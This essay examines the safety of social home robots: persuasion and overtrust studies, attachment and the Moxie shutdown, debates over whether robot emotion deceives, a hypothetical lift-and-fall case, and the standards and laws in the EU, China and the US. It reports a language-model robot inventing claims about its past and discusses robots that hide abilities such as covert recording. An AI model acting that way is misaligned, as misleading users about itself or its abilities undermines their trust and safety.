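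The same laboratory found in other experiments that emotional expression helped people finish the task faster. A stressed voice can therefore be a useful alarm if the emergency is real, but a company could misuse the same voice to sell a battery upgrade. Scheutz and Crowell call such displays partly deceptive because the robot did not feel stress as a person does, although its goals were urgent.

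### Robots with language models

Most of these experiments used scripted robots or hidden operators. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) reports that research on robots with language models had not yet measured persuasion by whether people changed their decisions to follow the robot's suggestions. Wang, Xu and colleagues reviewed 86 studies of such robots, which used many different methods and measures, and found that the research is still largely exploratory.

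Early evidence suggests that one problem is that a robot with a language model can invent things about itself. In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a participant asked a robot whether it was the one she had seen when she walked past another building. The robot made up an answer, saying that it probably was. Some participants also felt obliged to answer when the robot spoke to them. A chatbot can invent a past too, but users may find it easier to ignore a message than a robot that is looking at them.

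Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, showed 176 people a video in which a Furhat robot says it is time for a 4 p.m. dose of medicine that the user remembers as due at 5 p.m. When asked what they would do as the user, 113 chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered time. The researchers call this a tendency towards overtrust, but following the robot isn't obviously a mistake, since a written schedule may well be more reliable than memory. For many medicines an hour also makes little difference, though the result would be more worrying if the robot had doubled the dose.

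### What survives outside the laboratory

The best-tested effect outside the laboratory is that robots hold people's attention. In 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues published a trial with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some received Paro, a robotic seal; others received the same seal with its robotic features switched off; and the rest received usual care. Residents with the working seal looked at it more and talked more than those with the switched-off one. But agitation, measured with a standard questionnaire, did not differ between the groups, so greater engagement did not clearly lead to a medical benefit.

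Conformity may be weaker in everyday situations than questionnaires suggest. In *Who will you imitate?*, children at a school played an imitation game with other children and a Nao robot that sometimes made odd movements. Most said afterwards that they had copied the robot, but video showed they had copied the odd movements less than they claimed. The researchers suspect that the children gave the answer they thought was right.

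Overtrust in emergencies is the hardest effect to test realistically, because researchers can't put participants in real danger. Alan Wagner, who worked on the evacuation study, still held in a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, that people tend to overtrust robots. His evidence comes from simulated evacuations, so nobody knows how often people would follow an unreliable robot in a real fire.

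### Why trust can make a reliable robot less safe

Overtrust is a safety problem because people who trust a robot more may check it less. Suppose a robot delivers 1,000 doses of medicine and 2% of them are wrong. A nurse checks 90% of the doses and catches every error she checks, so two of the 20 wrong doses reach patients. The maker then halves the error rate and gives the robot a warmer manner. The nurse trusts it more and checks only half the doses, so five of the ten wrong doses reach patients, more than before, even though the robot makes fewer errors.

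It is uncertain whether a warmer manner reduces checking, because most experiments measure self-reported trust. Researchers could test this by giving a robot a known error rate, varying only its social behaviour, and counting how often nurses open the pill box to check it.

Children, isolated older people and people with dementia may face the greatest risk. A seven-year-old may go along with a robot even when she can see that it is wrong. An older woman who lives alone may be able to doubt the robot but have no one nearby to ask for a second opinion. Someone with dementia may have good reason to rely on the robot's memory, but his own memory loss also makes it hard for him to notice the robot's mistakes. The owner of a home robot is often its only supervisor, so these homes may have no effective oversight.

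### Attachment and the closure of Moxie's maker

People also become attached to robots. *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?* found that people may feel more empathy when something bad happens to a physical robot than to a simulated one. Torras cites the psychologist Sherry Turkle's point that a robot's emotions may be simulated, but the feelings it evokes in people are real. Researchers disagree about whether to encourage such feelings. David Levy considers it normal for people to fall in love with robots, while Joanna Bryson argues that robots should be servants that their owners can switch off whenever they like.

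Attachment to a robot may comfort a lonely person, but it can also leave them more isolated. Torras describes the worry that an easy relationship with a robot could weaken someone's motivation for harder relationships with people. Families may also visit less if they think the robot is looking after their relative. Fewer people would then be there to notice a bruise or a missed meal, and the robot may not notice either.

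People can lose a robot they are attached to when the company behind it closes. Embodied, a Californian company, sold a talking robot called Moxie for about $800 as a companion for children aged five to ten. In December 2024, it announced that it was closing after a funding round collapsed. Ars Technica's *Startup will brick $800 emotional support robot for kids without refunds* (2024) reported that Moxie would stop working without its cloud service. The company gave parents a letter to help them explain the closure to their children, and some parents posted videos of children crying. Embodied later offered OpenMoxie, software that lets owners run the service on their own computers, but many families would need technical help to use it.

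The videos show that some children were upset, but they don't establish how many were or for how long. A child may also grieve for a lost toy, but a social robot can stop answering because an investor has withdrawn, which doesn't usually happen with toys. People with dementia could find a company's closure particularly hard, because they may forget the explanation and ask every morning why the robot won't speak.

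A company that stays in business can also exploit attachment. If it doubles the subscription price, parents must either pay or take away what their child regards as a friend. Makers could reduce both problems by keeping basic functions on the robot itself, giving several months' notice, and depositing the server software with a third party that would release it if the company failed. On-board processing also helps with privacy.

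### Do social cues deceive?

Some philosophers object to companion robots even if they work perfectly. Robert Sparrow argued in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002) that robot pets for lonely older people depend on deception. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A robot pet greatly benefits a lonely person only if she believes, at some level, that it cares about her.
2. The robot doesn't care about her, so this belief is false.
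3. People have a duty to see the world as it is, even when a false belief would be comforting.
4. It is therefore wrong to design or sell robots in order to encourage this belief.

Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey put more weight on harm. In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2021), they argue that a robot can deceive people even if nobody intended it to, because what matters is the false impression people form. A parent who thinks a robot understands her child may leave them alone together. This argument requires only that mistaken beliefs can lead to bad decisions, not that people have a general duty to see the world accurately.

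Sparrow's claim that the benefit depends on a false belief is doubtful. People cry at films without believing that the characters exist, and someone may enjoy a robot seal similarly. In *Are Emotional Robots Deceptive?* (2012), Mark Coeckelbergh questions whether robots need genuine emotions, given that people often don't meet this standard. Nurses, for example, sometimes show more affection than they feel. He has since compared such technology to a magic show, in which the performer and the audience create the illusion together.

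The comparison with a show fits an adult who bought the robot for fun, but it fits poorly for someone with dementia who thinks the robot seal is alive, because she doesn't know it is a performance. A nurse who pretends to be fond of a patient can still recognise that he is having a stroke, but a robot's kind voice is no evidence that the robot can do the same.

John Danaher distinguishes three kinds of deception in *Robot Betrayal* (2020). A robot may mislead people about the outside world, seem to have an inner state or ability that it lacks, or hide one that it has. He doesn't think apparent emotion is usually deceptive, because we also judge what other people feel mainly by whether their behaviour is consistent. He worries more about hidden abilities, as when a robot turns its head away but keeps recording through another camera.

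Danaher is right that hidden abilities are a serious problem, but his defence of apparent emotion is less convincing, because there is often evidence about a robot besides its behaviour. If an engineer can see that the program plays "I missed you" every time the robot starts up, the sentence is no evidence that it missed anyone. The most dangerous false belief may be about a robot's abilities. Someone who wrongly thinks her robot will call an ambulance if she falls may not carry an alarm, whereas thinking that it loves her may do her no harm.

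### Does it help to say "this is a machine"?

An obvious remedy is for the robot to tell people what it is. The best evidence comes from an experiment with children, published by Caroline van Straten and colleagues in 2020, in which 144 eight- and nine-year-olds interacted with a Nao robot. Some learned that it lacked human abilities such as emotions and self-consciousness. These children saw the robot as less humanlike and trusted it less, but felt just as close to it. Disclosure may therefore reduce overtrust in children without protecting them from grief if the robot stops working.

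Telling adults that they are talking to a machine has a large effect when they would otherwise think it was a person. Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,000 customers and found that purchases fell by almost 80% when a chatbot said at the start that it was a machine. A robot in the room is visibly a machine, so saying so gives adults little new information. Torras points out that people tend to respond to machines as if they had some kind of consciousness, even when they know they are talking to a machine.

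More detailed explanations can change what people think without clearly changing what they do. In the medicine experiment, half the participants saw the robot explain where its schedule came from. They were less likely to blame the user's memory for the disagreement (22% versus 50% of the others) and more likely to suspect that somebody had changed the robot's settings (35% versus 5%). Among people who chose one of the two times, 63% of those who saw the explanation still followed the robot, compared with 73% of the rest. This difference wasn't statistically significant, though the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

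It would probably help more if the robot stated its limits when they mattered, for example by saying "I can't tell whether this tea is hot". González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest that robots should signal uncertainty when their information is less reliable, but they haven't yet tested whether this would help students resist wrong answers. A robot that uses a language model would also need a way to estimate when the model is likely to be wrong, or it would express doubt at the wrong times.

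Even a clear statement won't help someone who can't remember it. A woman with dementia might be upset to hear every morning that her companion robot feels nothing, then forget it by lunchtime. Her family and the care staff need to know what the robot can't do, because they decide how often to look in on her.

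## Whether the three properties together create a new safety problem

An autonomous robot needs supervision, but its social influence can weaken that supervision if people trust the robot and so check on it less. Some researchers think that because a robot's properties can interact in this way, robots pose a distinct safety problem rather than several separate sets of risks.

### The argument

The argument runs as follows:

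1. An autonomous robot acts without a person deciding on each movement, so people can often correct a mistake only after it has begun.
2. A situated robot works in surroundings so varied that nobody can list every dangerous case beforehand.
3. An embodied robot's mistakes can injure people, sometimes permanently, and its body may make people less careful.
4. The usual safeguard against each of these problems works only if at least one of the other properties is absent.
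5. Therefore, a robot with all three properties can be unsafe even if its designers have applied the usual safeguard against each problem.

Without premise 4, the argument shows only that a robot poses several kinds of risk. Premise 4 is plausible because a person can review a software agent's draft email before it is sent, but can't pause a fall to review it. Restoring a backup can undo a program's mistake, but it can't heal a broken hip. A fence can't protect someone whom a care robot has to touch.

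No single source makes the whole argument. Scheutz and Crowell propose that a body and autonomy together change how people behave, and they expect people to treat autonomous robots differently from both computers and cars. They compare a chess program with a robot footballer, which could take its prize money and leave. They call their experimental evidence indirect and suggest testing directly whether working beside an autonomous robot affects people the way working beside another person does.

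Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, argues more fully that the combination matters, but uses slightly different properties: embodiment, emergence (useful behaviour that nobody can fully predict) and social valence (people's tendency to respond to robots as if they were alive). He avoids the word "autonomy" because it suggests robots have intentions. Emergence overlaps with autonomy and situatedness, since an emergent robot finds its own way to deal with its circumstances.

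Calo's concern is legal. American courts have largely protected software makers from claims over lost data, but they allow claims when faulty software injures someone. To decide who is at fault, they often ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the injury. That question is hard to answer if engineers designed the machine to find solutions they did not expect. Calo therefore thinks systems that are both embodied and emergent pose the most acute challenge, because they can injure someone in a way that perhaps nobody foresaw.

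One of his examples is an old rule about accidents. If a barrel rolls out of a warehouse window and hits a passer-by, a court can infer that the warehouse owner was negligent, provided the owner had exclusive control of the barrel. If several robots help treat a hospital patient, she may be unable to show that anyone had exclusive control. The same could be true of a home robot under shared control. These cases show that courts may struggle to assign fault, but not that accidents are more likely.

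*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures come from mismatches between a robot's parts rather than from a flaw in any one part. A plan can make sense in words and still be physically dangerous, and the same movement can have a very different result if someone's posture changes slightly. Small errors can grow between perception and action, and steps that are each safe can be unsafe in combination. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes how errors in perception spread into reasoning, planning and action. Both papers are surveys concerned mainly with security, and neither measures how often such failures injure people.

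Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, are more cautious about how new the problem is. They acknowledge that researchers have studied robot safety for decades and that many of the risks extend those of AI without a body. But they think some risks arise only where the virtual and physical worlds meet.

### Removing one property at a time

One way to test premise 4 is to remove one property and see whether a safeguard starts to work. Calo uses a similar method to define a robot. A laptop with a camera can sense and process its surroundings but doesn't act on them physically. A remote-control car with a camera senses and acts, but its driver does the thinking.

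| Machine | What is missing | Risks that mostly vanish | Risks that remain | Safeguard that now works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telepresence robot that a person drives throughout | Autonomy | Unexpected plans; mistakes during unattended work | Collisions, falls, lost connections, loss of privacy | The driver judges each movement before making it |
| Home assistant with only a speaker and microphone | A body that can move | Blows, trapped fingers, falling on someone | Loss of privacy, bad advice, misplaced trust, harm through connected devices | The owner can switch it off with little immediate danger |
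| Automatic machine in a fenced cell | Most of its situatedness | Most context-dependent hazards; most privacy and trust problems | Crushing anyone who gets inside | A gate switch stops the machine when someone enters |

The telepresence robot still works in a room that changes, but its operator has to interpret what is happening there. She may miss a hazard that the camera doesn't show, such as a drink that is too hot. Real machines also rarely lack autonomy completely. Calo mentions that NASA's Mars rover will not necessarily obey a command to drive off a cliff, and that a surgical robot combines the surgeon's movements with what it senses.

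A home assistant without a body can't harm people through direct contact, such as by dropping someone it is holding, but it can still cause physical harm. For example, if it controls an oven, it can start a fire. Calo imagines a room with a projected human figure that talks to visitors and can order takeaway food on credit, and thinks it would be somewhat arbitrary to deny that this system acts on the world.

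A humanoid that performs a recorded martial-arts routine beside an audience it doesn't sense is a more useful comparison than the fenced cell, because the fence keeps out people as well as changes in the surroundings. The humanoid isn't situated, but it can still kick a child who steps forward. Much of the fenced machine's safety therefore comes from its separation from people. Situatedness can also prevent accidents, since a robot that senses the child may be able to stop.

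These comparisons support premise 4, because each machine has a safeguard that a robot with all three properties may lack. But they rely on reasoning about typical machines, not on injury rates.

### Helping a frail woman to stand

A hypothetical case shows how the problems can combine. A frail 60 kg woman is sitting in an armchair with a blanket over her legs. She asks her home robot to help her stand, as it has done hundreds of times. She is alone, and no remote operator is connected.

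1. The blanket hides her left foot, which is still on a footstool. The robot's perception software guesses that both feet are on the floor, and gives the planner this guess as if it were a fact.
2. The planner chooses its usual action, which is to take her forearms and draw her forwards and up. This would be reasonable if both feet were on the floor.
3. She used to keep one hand on the armrest, but after months without an accident she holds on to the robot with both hands.
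4. Halfway up, her left foot slips off the stool and she begins to fall. The robot detects the extra load and calls an operator.
5. The operator connects when the woman is already on the floor.

On the weakness in the first two steps, Ma and colleagues write that robots rarely pass on uncertainty between perception, planning and control, so they often go ahead when they should slow down or look again.

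A remote operator would almost certainly be too slow to prevent this fall. Even if the operator did intervene in time, the obvious command, cutting the power, could make things worse because the robot might let go of the woman or fall on her.

Limiting the robot's force can also be dangerous, because a limit that protects the woman from being crushed may leave the robot unable to hold her up. Suppose its designers limit the upward push of its arms to 140 N, the limit used in factories for steady pressure on the chest. The arms could then support only about 14 kg, less than a quarter of her weight.

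Designers could break the chain in several places:

| Link in the chain | Safeguard | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The robot guesses where her foot is | It asks her to move the blanket and waits until it can see both feet | It may mistake an empty slipper for a foot |
| The planner relies on the guess | The robot lifts her slightly, checks how her weight is distributed, and lowers her if something is wrong | This needs good force sensors and a chair that stays in place |
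| She lets go of the armrest | The robot lifts only while she keeps a hand on the armrest or a fixed rail | Some people can't grip well enough |
| Stopping makes her fall | The stop command lowers her into the chair before cutting the power | This may fail if the motors or the power supply fail |
| The operator connects too late | The operator connects before the lift and approves it | She sees into the home and still can't catch a fall |

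Lifting slightly and then checking seems the most useful of these, because it catches several kinds of error while the woman can still sit down safely. The operator is more useful before and after the lift than during it. After a fall, the operator can call an ambulance and stop the robot from pulling the woman up when she has a broken hip.

The safeguards may also fail together. Suppose that the robot misjudges her feet in 1 lift out of 200, she has let go of the armrest in half of all lifts, and the robot fails to lower her in time in a fifth of emergencies. If these are independent, the chance of a fall is:

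1/200 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/2,000

But her growing trust may mean that she now lets go in nine lifts out of ten. The blanket that hid her foot may also keep the robot from seeing it slip, so suppose that it fails to lower her in four out of five of these emergencies. The chance is then:

1/200 × 9/10 × 4/5 = 0.0036, or about 1 in 280

At ten lifts a day, she would fall about once every four weeks instead of once every 200 days. A company that tested the parts separately and multiplied the results would underestimate the risk by a factor of seven. To find the true rate, it would have to test the whole lift, with blankets and footstools, and check how users' habits change after months with the robot.

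Even the true rate wouldn't be enough to decide whether she should use the robot, because that also depends on what she would do without it. If she got up alone, she might fall more often than with the robot. A human carer can also misjudge where a foot is, but may feel her weight shift and lower her back into the chair.

### Cars, lifts and hammers

Ordinary safety engineering already deals with automated machines that have bodies, such as lifts, which carry passengers every day without an operator. If engineers can make lifts safe, perhaps they can make home robots safe with more of the same work.

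This objection challenges premise 4, but lifts are a weak counterexample because they are barely situated. The shaft shields a lift from most variation in its surroundings, and a lift can usually stop without hurting anyone. It is therefore more like the fenced machine than a home robot.

Driverless cars are a better counterexample because they have all three properties. Their makers can limit them to mapped streets and suitable weather, and road markings and traffic rules make other people's behaviour more predictable. A car can often pull over if something goes wrong, although stopping isn't always safe. Cars show that engineers can at least partly manage the combination by restricting where the machine works and what it does.

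These methods are harder to apply to a robot that helps people stand. Homes have no standard layout, and the robot can't do its job without touching someone. Unlike a car that can pull over, it may also have no safe way to stop while it is supporting a person's weight. The objection shows that the combination is neither unique to social robots nor beyond ordinary engineering. But the usual safeguards are still likely to fail together when a robot has to support or handle people in places that nobody has prepared for it.

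It can be hard to establish why a machine failed even when it isn't autonomous. When drivers alleged that software was making Toyota cars accelerate unexpectedly, the US Department of Transportation needed NASA engineers to investigate. According to Calo, their 2011 report cleared Toyota and attributed the problem to human error. After an accident involving a home robot, investigators might also have to work out what a learned model had inferred from a partly hidden foot.

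Others object that a robot is only a tool. Stanford CIS quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who couldn't think of a legal principle that would apply to robots but not be useful for computers. It also quotes the law professor Neil Richards and the roboticist Bill Smart, who consider robots "no different in essence than a hammer". They may be right, but premise 1 requires only that nobody chooses each of the robot's movements, which can be true of a tool. A hammer differs from a robot in this respect because its user chooses every blow.

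### Harm without a body

Software can also do serious harm without a body, which challenges premise 3. In *The Path of Robotics Law*, a reply to Calo, Balkin (2015) argues that the deeper source of harm is that these systems are programmable and interact with their surroundings. He points out that a falling laptop can break someone's toe, but this isn't what worries people about computers. A program that destabilises financial markets could be catastrophic without physically injuring anyone.

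Balkin is right that serious harm doesn't require a body, and software may harm far more people at once, so a theory of AI safety that covered only robots would miss much of the danger. This is consistent with premise 3, which is that a body adds ways of causing harm. Harm done by a body differs from harm done by software partly in whether people can undo it. After the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, which Calo mentions as an example of programs interacting unpredictably, exchanges cancelled some of the most extreme trades. Some software harm is irreversible too, since nobody can make a leaked medical record secret again.

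Balkin also doubts that a physical form explains why people respond socially to robots. He notes that toasters have bodies too, and attributes the response to interactivity. The evidence that presence increases compliance is some reason to disagree, but the evidence that it increases trust is weaker. In the invented case, the woman's trust might come mostly from months of successful lifts. She might trust a motorised chair just as much, so designers shouldn't assume that a less humanlike body would make her keep hold of the armrest.

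### Slow, local and countable

Robots may be easier to oversee than software agents in some ways. A home robot can injure only people near it, and it can't copy its body. Its maker can count and recall the robots it has sold. These facts weaken premise 1, because people may still be able to correct the fleet even if they can't correct a single movement.

However, robots can do harm quickly where speed matters most, since a blow or a fall can be over before an operator reacts. Keeping harm local helps only if someone nearby can intervene. The frail woman was alone with her robot in her living room, so it could hurt only her, but nobody else was there to intervene.

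A company can also count its robots more easily than it can count the effects of a software update. Suppose a company sends a faulty update to 10,000 robots, each of which helps someone stand ten times a day. If the fault causes one fall in 10,000 lifts, about ten people will fall on the first day. If the company updates only 100 robots at first, it can expect about one fall in ten days, and it can withdraw the update before most customers receive it. But those 100 robots might well have no falls in the first week, so the company should also look for near misses before it updates the rest.

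## What standards and laws cover

Standards and laws determine whether a company has to look for near misses, or test a robot at all before selling it. A standard is a set of technical rules that experts agree on, and following it is usually voluntary. But Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that companies have little choice once customers or regulators demand certification. A law binds a company whatever its customers want, and may let an injured person claim compensation.

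European law sets broad goals for a product's safety and presumes that a maker meets them if it follows a standard that the European Commission has officially recognised for that purpose. Where no such standard exists, the goals still apply, but the maker has to work out how to meet them.

| Instrument | Status | Whom it addresses | Property it mainly regulates | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
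| ISO 13482:2014 | Published, voluntary | Makers of personal care robots | Embodiment | Robot toys; agreed limits for impacts |
| Revision of ISO 13482 | Final draft in mid-2026 | Makers and suppliers of service robots | Embodiment, with clauses on autonomy | Robot toys; measurable limits on social effects |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft, planned for 2028 | Makers of balancing robots for workplaces | Embodiment | Homes, public places, robots steered only by a person |
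| ISO 25874 | Working draft | Makers of industrial and service robots | Embodiment | Lifting people; robots under ISO 10218 or 13482 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Makers, importers and distributors | Embodiment and autonomy | Many household appliances; how owners use the robot |
| EU AI Act | Applies in stages to 2028 | Providers and professional users of AI | Autonomy and social behaviour | Most high-risk duties for AI in machinery |
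| EU Product Liability Directive | For products sold from 9 December 2026 | Makers, importers and some sellers | All three, after harm occurs | Prevention; careless operators |
| EU toy rules | Directive now, new regulation from August 2030 | Toy makers, importers and distributors | Embodiment; later also mental health | Robots that aren't toys |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In force since July 2026 | Providers of AI services | Social behaviour | Blows and falls |
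| US federal product and privacy law | In force | Makers, sellers and online services | Embodiment; children's data | Approval of robots before sale |
| California and New York companion laws | In force | Operators of AI companions | Social behaviour | Physical harm |

The table has no separate row for situatedness. Most of these instruments deal with it by calling for the maker to consider foreseeable uses, or by not covering the places where people behave least predictably.

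### ISO 13482 and its revision

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), known as ISO 13482, covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. It includes robots that touch people, and where appropriate also protects pets and property. It excludes toys, medical devices and anything faster than 20 km/h. The standard itself warns that there were no complete, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from impacts when it came out. (The factory contact limits came two years later.)

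The British standards body, BSI, says the standard was revised partly because the 2014 edition paid too little attention to the requirements of particular types of robot and did not fully reflect what available robot parts could do. It says the new edition draws on manufacturers' experience of certification.

The revised standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers both personal and commercial use. It reached the final-draft stage in July 2025, according to ISO, and was still unpublished in June 2026. An earlier version of the revision (2024) drops the existing standard's clauses on robots that carry people and adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and riding in lifts. It also has separate clauses on autonomous decisions, mental stress and whether people notice the robot, and it distinguishes autonomous, semi-autonomous and manual modes.

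For most hazards, the 2024 draft sets out the same steps. The maker first tries to remove the hazard through design, then adds protective devices, then warns users about any remaining risk, and finally checks that the measures work. For example, a maker could widen a gap in the robot's elbow so that it can't trap a finger. If that is impossible, the maker could add a sensor that stops the joint. A warning in the manual comes after these measures because toddlers can't read it.

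The same steps are harder to apply to a wrong decision, such as a robot's planner choosing to hand someone hot tea. Designers can't prevent that error by widening a gap, and a rule or an extra sensor covers only the cases they thought of.

### Jae-Seong Lee's criticism

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean research institute, thinks the revision does not deal with the hardest problem. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that safety is "not a fixed property of the machine alone", because a robot changes what people do, which in turn changes what the robot perceives and does next. He says the standard mentions hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong decisions, but has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that arise from the relationship between people and the robot.

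For example, tests of the robot on the day of sale would not reveal the hazard that arises when the frail woman stops holding the armrest, because she still holds it at the time.

The committee doesn't seem to have replied to Lee publicly, but its documents seem to address some of the criticism. The 2024 draft has a subsection on checking the measures against wrong autonomous decisions, and ISO has a separate document of test methods for the 2014 standard. But the maker decides which tests are necessary from its own risk assessment, and ISO allows it to use other tests and settings instead, so two companies could test similar robots quite differently. Lee's complaint about enforcement is weaker, because enforcing rules is the job of governments and courts.

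A numerical limit on overtrust would also be premature, since researchers have rarely measured whether people check a robot's work. A standard could still require a test. For example, a maker could give 50 users a robot programmed to make harmless mistakes, count how many they catch in the first week and again after three months, and redesign the robot if the number falls sharply. This would be slow and expensive, but it would measure the hazard Lee describes.

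Lee also asks whose body and behaviour count as normal. He cites the argument that older people, often the main intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the working groups. The 2024 draft partly supports him. It refers makers to existing standards on the size and speed of human bodies, and a footnote adds that they should consider whether the figures suit elderly people and children, but it gives no alternative figures for these groups.

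### Robots that need power to balance

ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), for robots that may fall when they lose power. It covers robots with any number of legs, wheels and arms. Franklin told ZDNet Korea that the committee grouped robots by how they balance because defining a humanoid had proved difficult. The project began in May 2025 on a three-year schedule, so the standard would be published around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part.

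The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It does not cover robots that rely solely on a person to control their speed and direction. For homes, it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. If a maker sold the same humanoid to a warehouse and a family, the standard written for its balance problem would therefore apply only in the warehouse.

There is a reasonable argument for starting with workplaces. The project's leader, a safety engineer at the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told ZDNet Korea that a factory can control access and train its workers, whereas a home may contain babies and pets. He calls the home the final destination. But companies are already taking orders for home humanoids, so some may arrive before the standard for warehouses is finished, let alone one for homes.

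A third project, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, or ISO 25874, would set requirements common to industrial and service robots. It was still a working draft when its latest comment period closed. The draft excludes robots that ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 already covers, so it may be most useful for robots that fit neither standard. It also excludes transporting or lifting people, one of the most dangerous things a care robot could do.

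### The IEEE report

In 2025, an IEEE study group on humanoids published a report by Prather and Keller that proposes a way to fill these gaps. More than 60 people worked on it, according to The Robot Report. The group recommends that standards bodies first agree on how to classify all robots by what they can physically do, how they behave and where they work. "Humanoid" would not be a class, because nobody can say exactly how human a robot has to look to count as one.

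The next step is to measure stability. Existing standards for mobile robots cover whether a shifting load tips the robot over, but not whether its balance controller can recover from a push. The group wants ASTM and IEEE, two other standards bodies, to develop measures and repeatable tests, such as walking on uneven ground, carrying loads and recovering from shoves. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, would then turn the results into minimum safety requirements.

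For contact with people, the report suggests zones where a robot can fall safely and a more stable stance when somebody is near. It also recommends standard ways of telling users what a robot can't do. It does not specify how many malfunctions are acceptable in each kind of use.

Safety engineers rate a protective function by how rarely it fails dangerously. A common rating, performance level d, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, or at most one every 20 days across 10,000 robots that each run for five hours a day. The report objects that such ratings assume a function either works as specified or breaks, whereas balance calls for predictions and probabilities. Learned planners raise a related problem. A planner may misjudge where a woman's foot is without being broken, and the rating doesn't count that mistake.

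Car makers have a standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but misjudges its surroundings. A similar standard for home robots would address more of the problem of situatedness than another limit on force would. But progress may be slow. Sárosi found that research on humanoid safety covers standards much less often than physical safety, and that key standards lag behind the technology.

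### European law

The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006, comes closest to a law for social robots. It requires makers to reduce the risks from moving parts and the psychological stress that working near a machine may cause. Machines that learn and operate with some autonomy must respond to people appropriately and make their planned actions understandable. A mobile machine with an autonomous mode must, where relevant, let a remote supervisor receive alerts and stop it. The regulation doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise.

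Makers can assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must assess a machine if machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the robot. It is unclear whether this includes a model that stops learning before sale. A planner that chooses what to pick up may not count as performing a safety function, so it might not need an outside assessment even though its mistakes can scald someone.

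The AI Act might have closed this gap, but the EU changed it in 2026. The amending regulation, known as the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for the duties on high-risk AI, which are the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as employment and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

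Besides postponing these duties, the Omnibus changed how the Act applies to robots. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that it moved machinery to another part of the Act's list of product laws, to avoid regulating the same component twice. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that AI in machinery is now outside the direct scope of the high-risk rules. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) still lists machinery among the products with the 2028 deadline. This is probably a simplification, because that deadline applies to the part of the list that machinery has left.

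Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI that exploits a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A companion robot that pressed a confused man to spend his savings could break this rule. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Organisations have also had to tell people when a system reads their emotions from their face or voice. A robot that reads emotions may also fall under the high-risk rules from December 2027, because the Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use.

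A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers security. Since 11 September 2026, makers of connected products have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Their main duties, including providing security updates, begin on 11 December 2027. The Act doesn't require a company to keep a companion robot's cloud service running, so it would not have prevented Moxie's shutdown.

### Who pays for an injury in Europe

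The revised Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim compensation for a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. Software now counts as a product. When judging whether a robot is defective, a court has to consider the robot's ability to keep learning. A maker can be liable for a defect caused by its own later update to the robot, or by its failure to supply a necessary security update.

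This partly addresses the responsibility gap, because compensation doesn't depend on finding someone to blame. The old man whose wrist a learning robot breaks still has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. But if he presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence, such as the command log, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and he shows that a defect is likely.

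The Machinery Regulation also requires some safety systems that use machine learning to record data about their decisions and keep it for a year. The data is meant to help authorities check compliance. Because the requirement covers only safety functions, the log may not show why the robot's planning software made it lift a person's arm.

The directive limits what a victim can claim. It covers psychological harm only if the harm is medically recognised, which would include an anxiety disorder but not a child's ordinary sadness when a robot stops talking. Makers can also argue that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, though countries may restrict this defence. The directive applies only to defective products, so if the robot worked properly and an operator used it carelessly, the victim has to rely on national negligence law.

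### China and the United States

China regulates human-like AI mainly for its emotional effects, under rules that took effect in July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in December 2025 that covered services that imitate a human personality and engage people emotionally. The draft required providers to remind users that they were talking to an AI, to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over when a user spoke of suicide. It also required a guardian's consent before children used a service for emotional companionship, and barred providers from imitating an older user's relatives.

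A talking robot could come under such rules through the service that generates its conversation. The rules address attachment and deception, which standards largely omit, but they don't limit how fast the robot's arm can move. China is also introducing identity codes for humanoids. A code could help investigators trace a robot to its maker, but it wouldn't identify who was operating the robot.

The United States has no federal approval process for home robots. A company that sells one must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission, normally within 24 hours, if it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and the commission can seek a recall. The law is stricter for children's toys, whose makers must meet a mandatory toy standard and have an accepted laboratory test the product before sale. Federal privacy law also requires online services, including connected toys, to get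 a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13.

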